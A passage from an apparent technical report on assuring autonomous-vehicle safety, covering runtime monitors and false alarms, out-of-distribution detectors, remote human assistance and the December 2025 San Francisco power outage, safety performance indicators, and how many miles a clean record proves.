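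*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the general rule that the probability of two components both failing is the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the covariance, which measures how far the failures tend to occur together. Over one hour in the shuttle example, the product contributes 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the covariance 9.9 × 10⁻⁶. Dependence has a smaller effect in the paper's example of three redundant components, of which two must succeed, where it raises the chance of system failure from about 34% to 37%. Each of those components fails 39% of the time, so joint failures are common even without dependence. Dependence matters far more when the safety argument relies on multiplying small probabilities.

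Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that monitors, planners and recovery mechanisms may share sensors, internal representations, clocks or control authority. Even separate equipment may not fail independently, because some situations are difficult for any design. Heavy rain, for example, makes a pedestrian harder to detect with both camera and lidar. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments showing that engineers cannot assume even deliberately different programs fail independently. If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, engineers should expect them to fail together more often than once in a million demands.

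### False alarms

A more sensitive monitor misses less but usually raises more false alarms, and these accumulate quickly because it makes so many decisions. At ten checks a second, the shuttle's monitor makes 36,000 an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a needless intervention, the rate is

36,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.036 per hour,

or one about every 28 hours per vehicle. A fleet of 1,000 would have 36 an hour.

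This calculation assumes that errors in successive checks are independent, but real errors tend to persist. If a reflection typically causes 100 wrong checks in a row, the shuttle stops once instead of 100 times, so the same error rate produces a needless stop only every 2,800 hours.

Persistent errors also weaken the popular remedy of waiting for two consecutive alarms before acting. With independent errors, a vehicle would then stop needlessly once in 28 million hours. If just 1% of wrong checks repeat at the next check, it would stop needlessly about 10,000 times as often. Waiting for the second check also adds 0.1 seconds, during which the village shuttle travels 1.4 metres.

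Ellis and colleagues point out that a needless stop is likely less serious than hitting a pedestrian. That is reasonable as a comparison of single events, but stopping in traffic is also hazardous. Suppose a car is following the shuttle one second behind, both at 14 m/s on a dry road, and the shuttle brakes needlessly at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the car still hits the shuttle at about 32 km/h.

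Frequency matters as well as severity. If failures are independent, the fleet of 1,000 would let through one unsafe command every 1,000 hours and make 36,000 needless stops in the same time. Missed commands would remain the bigger problem only if a needless stop did, on average, less than 1/36,000 as much harm as a missed command. Many needless stops would do no harm, such as those on an empty road, but the engineers would need evidence before relying on that.

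Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor may need stronger assurance against false alarms than against misses. A miss does harm only if the main controller has also failed, so it may be enough to show that the chance of the monitor having a fault that causes misses is about one in a thousand. A false alarm can do harm without any other failure, so unless its consequences are modest, the chance of a fault that causes false alarms may have to be as low as one in a million. Testing that shows false alarms to be rare can relax this requirement.

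Their example of a dangerous false alarm is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that the system carrying the data had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The alarm triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

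### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs compute

Both kinds of error are harder to control when the monitored component is learned, because the monitor usually has no correct answer to compare with the component's output. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, study a neural network that uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centre line. Their monitor can use this estimate and signals from the aircraft and its navigation system, but none of these gives the true position.

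Out-of-distribution detectors have the easier task of checking whether an input resembles the training data. They reduce each input to a score and flag the input if its score crosses a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main families of these detectors.

Some detectors use the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. If the network assigns 0.55 to "pedestrian", 0.40 to "cyclist" and 0.05 to "road sign", its confidence is 0.55, and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the image.

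Others use features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a label. The Mahalanobis method first calculates the average feature vector μ_c for each class c in the training data. It then measures how far the new image's features z are from the nearest average:

D = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Σ describes how the features vary among training images of the same class. A given deviation counts for less in a direction where those images vary widely. Many other scores exist, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about twenty scores.

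### How well the detectors work

Evaluations commonly report the AUROC, which measures how well a detector's scores distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs (*Epistemic Deep Learning*, 2025). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Another common method sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measures the proportion of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts.

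At that setting, Li and colleagues found that confidence-based methods missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average, across 14 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Feature-based methods can also fail badly. In a smaller test, the team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

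The 95% setting produces far too many false alarms for an acting monitor. A detector that rejects 5% of familiar images at ten images a second raises 1,800 false alarms an hour, 50,000 times as many as in the earlier calculation. Loosening the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss even more unfamiliar images. If 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, at most about 1 alarm in 1,250 would be genuine even at the 95% setting. These rates come from separate photographs, so they do not directly predict performance on video, where a detector could combine several seconds of images.

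Detection of unfamiliar images improves only slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues tested a very large network on a difficult benchmark and estimated that even the best possible use of its features would leave the AUROC more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Training a network on examples of unfamiliar images improved detection on most of their benchmarks, but it also made the network more than 10% less accurate on familiar objects in altered images. For a shuttle that has to recognise pedestrians in the rain, that loss would outweigh the improvement in detection.

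### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect mistakes. Confidence-based scores measure doubt about which known label applies, and familiar inputs can also cause that doubt. For example, many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Li and colleagues found that the detectors could barely distinguish these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

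Good perception can also make a change in the input harder to detect. Developers want the shuttle's network to recognise pedestrians equally well in sunshine and snow, so they train it to disregard the difference. The more they succeed, the less its features and confidence reveal about the snow. If the network still recognised everyone correctly, the shuttle would not need to brake because of the snow.

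*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) proposes a monitor that predicts unreliable perception directly. It learns from labelled data how the perception component's reliability varied with conditions such as image blur, and expresses the result as rules that engineers can inspect. This is closer to what the shuttle needs, but the monitor can learn only from errors someone has identified. If nobody labelled the pedestrians the network missed at dusk, the rules may classify dusk as safe.

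Perception software can make the monitor's work easier by reporting its own limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that components report an unknown or degraded status when their assumptions fail, so that other software does not treat a guess as a fact. Such reports help only with problems the component can represent. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) cautions that better calibration, which brings predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies, cannot reveal a hazard that is not among the possibilities a model includes. If the shuttle's model cannot represent a cable hanging across the road, more accurate probabilities for cars and pedestrians will not help it detect one.

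On this evidence, a detector of unfamiliar inputs should not be allowed to brake hard. It is more useful in observing mode, where it can select images for engineers to review. It could also slow the shuttle gently after several seconds of unfamiliar images, if trials showed that this happened rarely enough.

### Who checks the monitor?

If driving software needs a monitor because nobody can verify it, the monitor needs assurance too, and so would a second monitor added to check the first. The usual answer is to end the chain of monitors with a component simple enough to verify directly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accordingly recommends architectures that limit reliance on parts that would otherwise need a high degree of trust, such as learned algorithms.

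The British nuclear power station Sizewell B, for example, has two protection systems. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a plausible claim that the software is free of faults. The secondary one is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect" and express the remaining doubt as a probability.

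This approach also avoids part of the difficulty with independence. Let P be the probability that the monitor contains any fault that could make it miss an unsafe command. Whether it contains one depends on its design and stays the same in sunshine and rain. If engineers know P and the main controller's failure rate F, they can therefore multiply the two without assuming that the components fail independently. They must still add M, the rate of failures from mechanisms that both components share:

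rate of unsafe commands that get through ≤ M + F × P.

In the shuttle example, M is 10⁻⁵ per hour and F, which excludes the shared failures, is 9 × 10⁻⁵. If P is 0.01, the limit is 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, as before. Proving the monitor perfect would reduce the limit only to 10⁻⁵, because the camera could still be dazzled.

In practice, nobody knows F and P exactly. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that a dependence remains in assessors' beliefs about the system. An assessor who is too optimistic about the controller may be too optimistic about the monitor for the same reason, such as misplaced trust in the company that built both.

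The reply to the regress is convincing for simple checks, such as whether the speed exceeds a limit. It fails when the monitor needs information that no simple component can supply, such as where the pedestrians are. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, observe that autonomous vehicles build their model of the world with learned perception, whose accuracy engineers cannot assure by conventional means. If the monitor relies on that model, keeping its own code simple offers little protection.

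Bansal and colleagues' safety layer uses learned lane estimates to avoid needless stops. They compare the assumption that these estimates are correct with the usual assumption that the brakes work. The comparison is only partly persuasive, because technicians can inspect brakes and measure their force, whereas a lane detector might work on every road in the test and then fail at one faded marking.

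Verifying a monitor also doesn't help if it checks the wrong thing. The monitor on Flight 903 met its specification, so a proof of correctness would not have stopped it from blanking the instruments. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring properties from the safety case, because critical software usually meets its own specification even when the wider system is unsafe. On the A340, such a monitor could have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, and might have raised an alarm early in the flight, long before any engine ran short of fuel.

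Finally, a simple monitor may become more complex. Each needless stop gives engineers a reason to add maps, lane estimates or traffic predictions. The design by He and Schumann can switch between two neural networks before using the fallback. It chooses between them using simulation results that show where each performs well. This could keep the aircraft in normal operation for longer, but the monitor must correctly identify where an unverified network is safe.

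The shuttle's engineers could put this extra knowledge in a separate layer that can only reduce speed, and leave hard braking to a small, verified monitor with its own sensor. A mistake in the added layer might delay passengers, but it could not prevent the monitor from braking. The shuttle would also approach doubtful situations more slowly, so it would need to brake hard less often.

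## What can remote human supervisors do, and how many are needed?

A shuttle that stops when uncertain also needs a way to start again. At the railway crossing, a plastic bag blowing about on the far side could look like an obstruction and keep the shuttle at the line until the wind drops. A person in a control room could check the camera image and confirm that the way is clear. All seven American companies that answered a Senate inquiry in early 2026 employ people to give vehicles this kind of help.

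### Four supervisory roles

An on-board safety driver takes the controls when something goes wrong. A remote driver steers and brakes over a radio link. A remote assistant answers questions and suggests paths, while the driving software keeps control. A fleet dispatcher decides where vehicles go and whether the service should run at all. Job titles are a poor guide to these roles. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists many overlapping terms, including "remote operator" and "teleoperator". It is more useful to ask who decides, how quickly, and what happens without a connection.

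| Role | Who decides how the vehicle moves? | How fast must the person respond? | What happens if the link fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board safety driver | The person, after taking over | Within a second or two | Nothing changes, because the person is in the vehicle |
| Remote driver | The person, continuously | Within a fraction of a second | The vehicle has to stop by itself, perhaps in mid-manoeuvre |
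| Remote assistant | The driving software, which can reject advice | Within seconds or minutes | The vehicle continues without advice or moves to a minimal risk condition |
| Fleet dispatcher | The driving software, within the dispatcher's instructions | Within minutes | Vehicles follow their last instructions, and nobody can recall them |

A control room may divide this work among several people. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a fleet manager watches the whole fleet, ranks incoming requests and forwards those about driving to remote operators, who each handle one vehicle at a time.

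The seven companies described their practice in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can advise a truck but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. May Mobility's assistants suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes, but the software can reject, adjust or delay them. Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), but can take over only when it is stopped or nearly stopped. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, but at the time of its letter, staff had used it only in training.

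### Restarting a vehicle and avoiding a collision

These companies have good reason to keep remote driving slow, because the vehicle keeps moving while the signal travels and the driver reacts. Suppose the village shuttle's own detector fails at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and a remote driver has to stop it for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead on a wet road. If the link takes 0.15 seconds each way and the driver needs two seconds to notice the pedestrian and brake, the shuttle covers 32 metres before it begins to slow. It hits the pedestrian at about 44 km/h. An on-board computer that reacted in half a second would have stopped the shuttle just in time.

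When the shuttle is stopped at the kerb, a 20-second delay only makes its passengers wait 20 seconds longer. A safety case can therefore rely on remote assistance to get a stopped vehicle moving, if it separately shows that the vehicle is safe while it waits. Waymo states in its letter that it does not design assistance requests to help with real-time collision avoidance. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway.

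The condition about waiting assumes that the vehicle has stopped somewhere harmless and that the wait will be short. These assumptions are easy to overlook because they hold on most days.

Requesting help early can also give remote operators more time to decide. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) describes a design in which a computer simulates scenes that a car may soon encounter, and remote operators choose a path for each before the car arrives. This could help with roadworks around the next corner, but would be little help when a child runs into the road.

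A remote assistant's advice can introduce a hazard. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the companies' answers, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Every company had assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Software can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it cannot easily check the answer to a question it could not resolve itself. The safety case therefore has to treat a remote assistant's answer as a possible cause of an accident.

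### Attention and takeover

A safety driver has to watch continuously for rare events, which people do badly. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Better automation makes the task harder because the driver has less to do. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety driver on board. Even a driver who notices an alarm needs time to understand the situation. In simulator experiments, people often take several seconds to resume control, and longer if they were absorbed in something else.

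Most remote assistants don't have to keep watch for long periods. Waymo's assistants wait in a pool, answer one request, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. But they have to understand an unfamiliar street almost immediately. Routine could also make them less careful. An assistant who has confirmed 200 clear junctions in a row may check the next one less closely, much as train drivers can come to cancel a warning buzzer by reflex.

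The companies differ in how they schedule rest and monitor their assistants. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Tesla uses software to detect inattention, and Waymo measures the accuracy and speed of its assistants' answers. But none of the seven letters gives an error rate or shows how performance changes during a shift, so outsiders cannot tell which of these arrangements is adequate.

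### What the companies disclosed

The companies were more open about communication delay than about most other matters. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports average one-way delays from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional, whose delay in the other direction is 80. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The senator's staff consider this variation a serious risk and cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This concern applies well to Tesla, which permits remote driving and gave no figures, but it is weaker for remote assistance. Waymo says its average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a stationary car.

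How often vehicles ask for help matters much more for staffing, and all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo did say that requests per mile have fallen and that its software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. This suggests that its software has become better at driving around obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions has changed.

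Staffing numbers offer only a rough check on how often vehicles ask for help. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, and about 340 miles of driving for each hour an assistant is on duty. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, these figures are compatible with a request about every 3 miles (if the assistants are never idle) or about every 280 miles (if they are idle 99% of the time).

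### Staffing for an ordinary day

An operator that knows its own request rate can calculate the workload directly. The average number of assistants busy at one time is

L = N × r × s,

where N is the number of vehicles, r the number of requests each makes per hour, and s the hours needed to handle a request. Suppose the operator has 1,000 shuttles, each asking once every two hours, and an assistant needs 30 seconds per request:

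L = 1,000 × 0.5 × 30/3,600 ≈ 4.2.

About four assistants are busy on average, but four are not enough because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. Under the Erlang C formula, which call centres commonly use to calculate the resulting waits, a shuttle would wait on average about 22 seconds for a free assistant if there were five, and about half a second if there were eight. Eight assistants for 1,000 vehicles therefore looks ample and inexpensive.

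Other estimates depend just as heavily on how often vehicles are assumed to need help. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports Goodall's calculation that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. The 397-hour figure comes from the rate at which Waymo's automated driving system disengaged in California in 2018. That rate is a poor substitute for how often cars request help, since a car can ask for confirmation many times without disengaging. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) instead assumes that a supervisor takes control for 60 seconds during one merge on every 18-minute motorway trip. Supervising 1,000 vehicles in constant use would then keep about 56 people busy.

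### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check out of caution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

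Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. It detected the first dark signals around noon, and its cars handled them without notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

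Emergency crews were already having trouble with Waymo cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the CPUC on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm that met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire unit heading for a burning building near Grant Avenue. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders about it at 5:43 pm, and one was still on hold at 5:53. In the meantime, the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

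Suspending the service did not clear the streets. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, because a car that takes no new passengers can still block a junction. Seven reports described cars obstructing public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

Waymo recorded 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 hearing, reports at least 63 such retrievals. It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be a count of stops rather than cars.

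The 1,593 stops overstate the effect of the confirmation requests, because they include waits in ordinary traffic jams. The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The count of 42 is probably too low, since dispatchers and firefighters had more urgent work than recording these incidents. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four.

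These facts emerged slowly. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) first suspected that the cars had lost mobile service, whereas Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog of requests. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that on 9 January Waymo declined to give the CPUC the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number three weeks later.

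### When many vehicles ask the same question

A similar outage would overwhelm the operator of the 1,000 shuttles. If each shuttle asks every five minutes instead of every two hours, the load becomes

L = 1,000 × 12 × 30/3,600 = 100.

The eight assistants, who seemed more than enough on an ordinary day, can answer 16 requests a minute. If each shuttle drives for five minutes between an answer and its next request, they can keep about 80 shuttles moving. The other 920 stand still, and each waits nearly an hour for a reply. The queue would approach this length within about 15 minutes. Even a much smaller outage, in which 40 shuttles needed help every five minutes and the other 960 behaved normally, would fully occupy all eight assistants.

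The ordinary staffing calculation wrongly treats requests for help as independent, the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of a controller and a monitor that share a camera. A power cut leaves every vehicle in the area needing help with the same problem at once. A flood could do the same, and so could a faulty software update, which might affect the whole fleet in every city. Adding two or three assistants would do little in any of these cases.

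Some robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them might mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge had also delayed staff answering its first responder hotline, so the city's route for reporting a blocked ambulance slowed when it was most needed.

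Keeping 100 people ready for a rare surge in requests would be expensive, so reducing the number of requests is more practical. Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. A Waymo director told the hearing that the company can also mark a region as having a blackout, after which its cars don't need to ask about each light (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should work well in the next power cut, but it removes a human check when traffic is unusually disorderly. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The number would be stronger evidence if Waymo had separated the crossings that an assistant confirmed from those the cars made alone.

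Zoox has a more general measure. It tracks how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary, whatever the cause of the surge. The vehicles already on the road still need somewhere to wait. Several companies have their vehicles pull over if the connection fails, but an overloaded control room can answer late even when the connection works. The shuttle could treat a wait of more than 60 seconds as a lost connection and move to the kerb. Better still, it could contact the control room before it enters the junction.

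The city wants companies to prepare emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them with local agencies. It had reason to ask for this before December, because during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response.

### A safeguard or a sign of weakness?

Companies present remote assistance as an additional safeguard. Waymo writes that its cars may request context even when they could confidently proceed. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla told the CPUC that human support is a safeguard used across the industry for rare situations. Waymo also cites its own comparison, in which its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers had in the same areas.

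Critics suspect that the use of remote assistants hides how limited the software is. In Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that companies keep these operations quiet because disclosure would show how far they are from real autonomy. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, told Axios after the outage that remote help might be more critical to safe operation than outsiders know. Critics can point to the school bus, the stalled cars and seven companies' refusal to publish their request rates.

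Neither side's evidence is conclusive. A good crash record is evidence that cars and assistants are safe together, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. Companies might be using secrecy to hide a weakness, but they also keep harmless information from competitors. Even the request rate would be hard to interpret, because a cautious car asks for help more often than a reckless one. If Waymo's cars had never asked for help with dark traffic signals, they would have caused less congestion in December and looked more autonomous, but they might have been more dangerous.

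Two other measurements would be more informative. One is how often a vehicle would have done something dangerous if nobody had answered. An operator could estimate this by recording the software's planned action before the assistant replied, then simulating the result. The other is how long vehicles obstruct traffic when answers are late, which the operator could test by delaying every answer in a simulated fleet.

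The CPUC already collects something close to the second measurement. It counts a "stoppage event" whenever a vehicle stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that only an expert review of each stop can establish whether the help was necessary. That is a reasonable objection to using the count to measure autonomy, but it matters less for emergency planning, because a stopped car delays an ambulance behind it by the same amount whether or not the help was necessary.

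## How much can operating data prove about safety?

A count of stopped vehicles measures a service's performance, but it supports or weakens a safety claim only if engineers have linked it to that claim and decided beforehand what count would cause concern. UL 4600's safety performance indicators (SPIs) link measurements to safety claims in this way.

### Building an indicator

The village shuttle's safety case claims that its sensors detect pedestrians at 40 metres. Nobody can test this claim directly in traffic, but the operator can count late detections, where the video shows a pedestrian in plain view at 40 metres and the log shows that the software first registered them at less than 30. Suppose tests before release imply two late detections per 100,000 km, and the engineers set the threshold at six. They also write down that, if the threshold is crossed, someone will review the video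 within two days and the shuttle will drive at no more than 34 km/h until the review is finished. At that speed, it can stop within 20 metres on a wet road.

Without the last step, a breach is only recorded in a database. Other responses include shorter maintenance intervals, a smaller operating area, new training data and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) links each indicator to assumptions, protective barriers, requirements and evidence as well as claims, so an engineer who sees a breach can trace what else depends on that indicator.

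Late detections are a leading indicator, because they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. On a dry road the shuttle needs 26 metres to stop, so it can still stop for a pedestrian it detects late, at 29 metres. Crashes are a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. In a small fleet, crashes are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, ten shuttles that each drive 200 km a day would have one about every seven months, and the operator would need years to notice that the rate had doubled. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but that serious collisions are much rarer and need more miles.

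A leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm, and some popular ones predict it poorly. California requires companies to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the software during testing. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted forecasting models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months, and estimated that the next would occur after 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat such a figure as a measure of safety. Doing so gives companies a reason to reduce takeovers rather than danger, and a driver who has come to trust the car may fail to take over when necessary. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also rejects extrapolating the trend in disengagements to support a safety claim.

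The count of late detections also omits pedestrians whom the software never detects, so it can stay below its threshold while the claim is false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* proposes "meta-SPIs" to catch this, including one that counts losses that occurred without any breach of a lower-level indicator. If the shuttle hits someone in a month with no late detections, the engineers need to improve their indicators as well as the shuttle.

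### Who chooses the indicators?

The people who know which claims matter seldom know what the vehicle can measure. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes how a German research project with about 40 partner institutions handled this problem for four prototype vehicles. It defines four roles. Safety engineers state the requirements. Function experts know how each component works and fails. System architects know how the components are connected. Coordinators bring the other three together and keep a shared log of proposed indicators.

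For a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the safety engineers start from the hazard and ask for the probability that the vehicle fails to detect the person. No component can report that probability, so the function experts suggest proxies, such as uncertainty estimates from the perception network, the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed. They also work upwards from component failures and suggest signals for overheating and for a perception function that has stopped working. The coordinators merge duplicates and record each indicator's description, unit, range of possible values and uncertainty. The architects then check whether the vehicle can collect and transmit each indicator. If it can't, the group has to find a substitute or accept that it can't monitor that quantity in operation.

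The team found that clear roles reduced confusion, which is plausible, but the only evidence is the team's own experience, with no comparison project. It did not achieve fully traceable documentation. The proxies also need separate validation, since a perception network can report high confidence in a scene where it has missed a person. The paper leaves thresholds out of scope, although an indicator needs a threshold to show a breach. More broadly, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as still conceptual rather than operational.

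### Six late detections

Suppose the shuttles complete 100,000 km and the operator counts six late detections instead of the two that the safety case implies. If late detections occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 2, the probability of six or more is

1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017.

If the safety case is right, a count this high should occur in about 1.7% of such periods. That justifies the planned response, because the claim is now in serious doubt and running at lower speed for a few days causes little disruption.

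If the true rate is two detections per 100,000 km, the chance of six or more over that distance is 1.7%. This differs from the probability that the safety case is right, which also depends on what was known before the count. Suppose the engineers had been 95% sure that the rate was two and thought there was a 5% chance that it was six. Exactly six detections are about 13 times as likely under the higher rate, so Bayes' theorem leaves a 59% probability that the rate is still two. The count also does not show that the rate has tripled, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.2 to 13.1 per 100,000 km. The rate may barely have changed or may be six times as high.

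The cause also can't be determined from the number alone. Four of the six detections might have come from one shuttle with a scratched lens, and then the events would not be independent and the 1.7% would be wrong. Under UL 4600's approach, a breach means that the claim is false. That is a sensible rule for deciding when to act, but when counts are small and random, some breaches will happen by chance.

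These chance breaches become more likely when engineers watch many indicators. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 1.7% false alarm rate, at least one will breach its threshold by chance in 28% of review periods. With about seven periods a year, the operator should expect two or three false alarms annually. Raising each threshold from six to eight would cut the chance of any false alarm per period to about 2%. But if the rate of late detections has tripled, the operator has a 55% chance of detecting the change within one period with a threshold of six, and only a 26% chance with a threshold of eight.

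A graded response avoids much of this trade-off. Six late detections could trigger a cheap video review, and eight could trigger a speed limit across the fleet. The engineers have to set both numbers before they see the data. If they choose the indicator, period and threshold afterwards, they can find an alarming or reassuring pattern in almost any log.

### Three hundred million miles

For the worst outcomes the operator hopes to count nothing at all, and then needs to know how much a clean record proves. Let p be the probability of a failure in any one mile. If miles are independent, the probability of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the record must be so long that a vehicle with rate p would have produced it no more than 5% of the time:

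e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

Demonstrating with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument famous in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so RAND calculated that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, allowing for the deaths that would occur along the way. It concluded that road testing alone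 could not establish safety before release.

The bound also assumes that the vehicle, its software and its surroundings stay the same throughout. Few companies would leave their software unchanged for 300 million miles, and one that found a fault after the first million would be expected to fix it.

### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

RAND's calculation leaves out evidence gathered before the first mile, such as the verification of a braking monitor. An assessor can include this evidence through Bayesian inference, by starting with a prior (a probability distribution over possible failure rates) and updating it as the miles accumulate. But when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can justify in detail.

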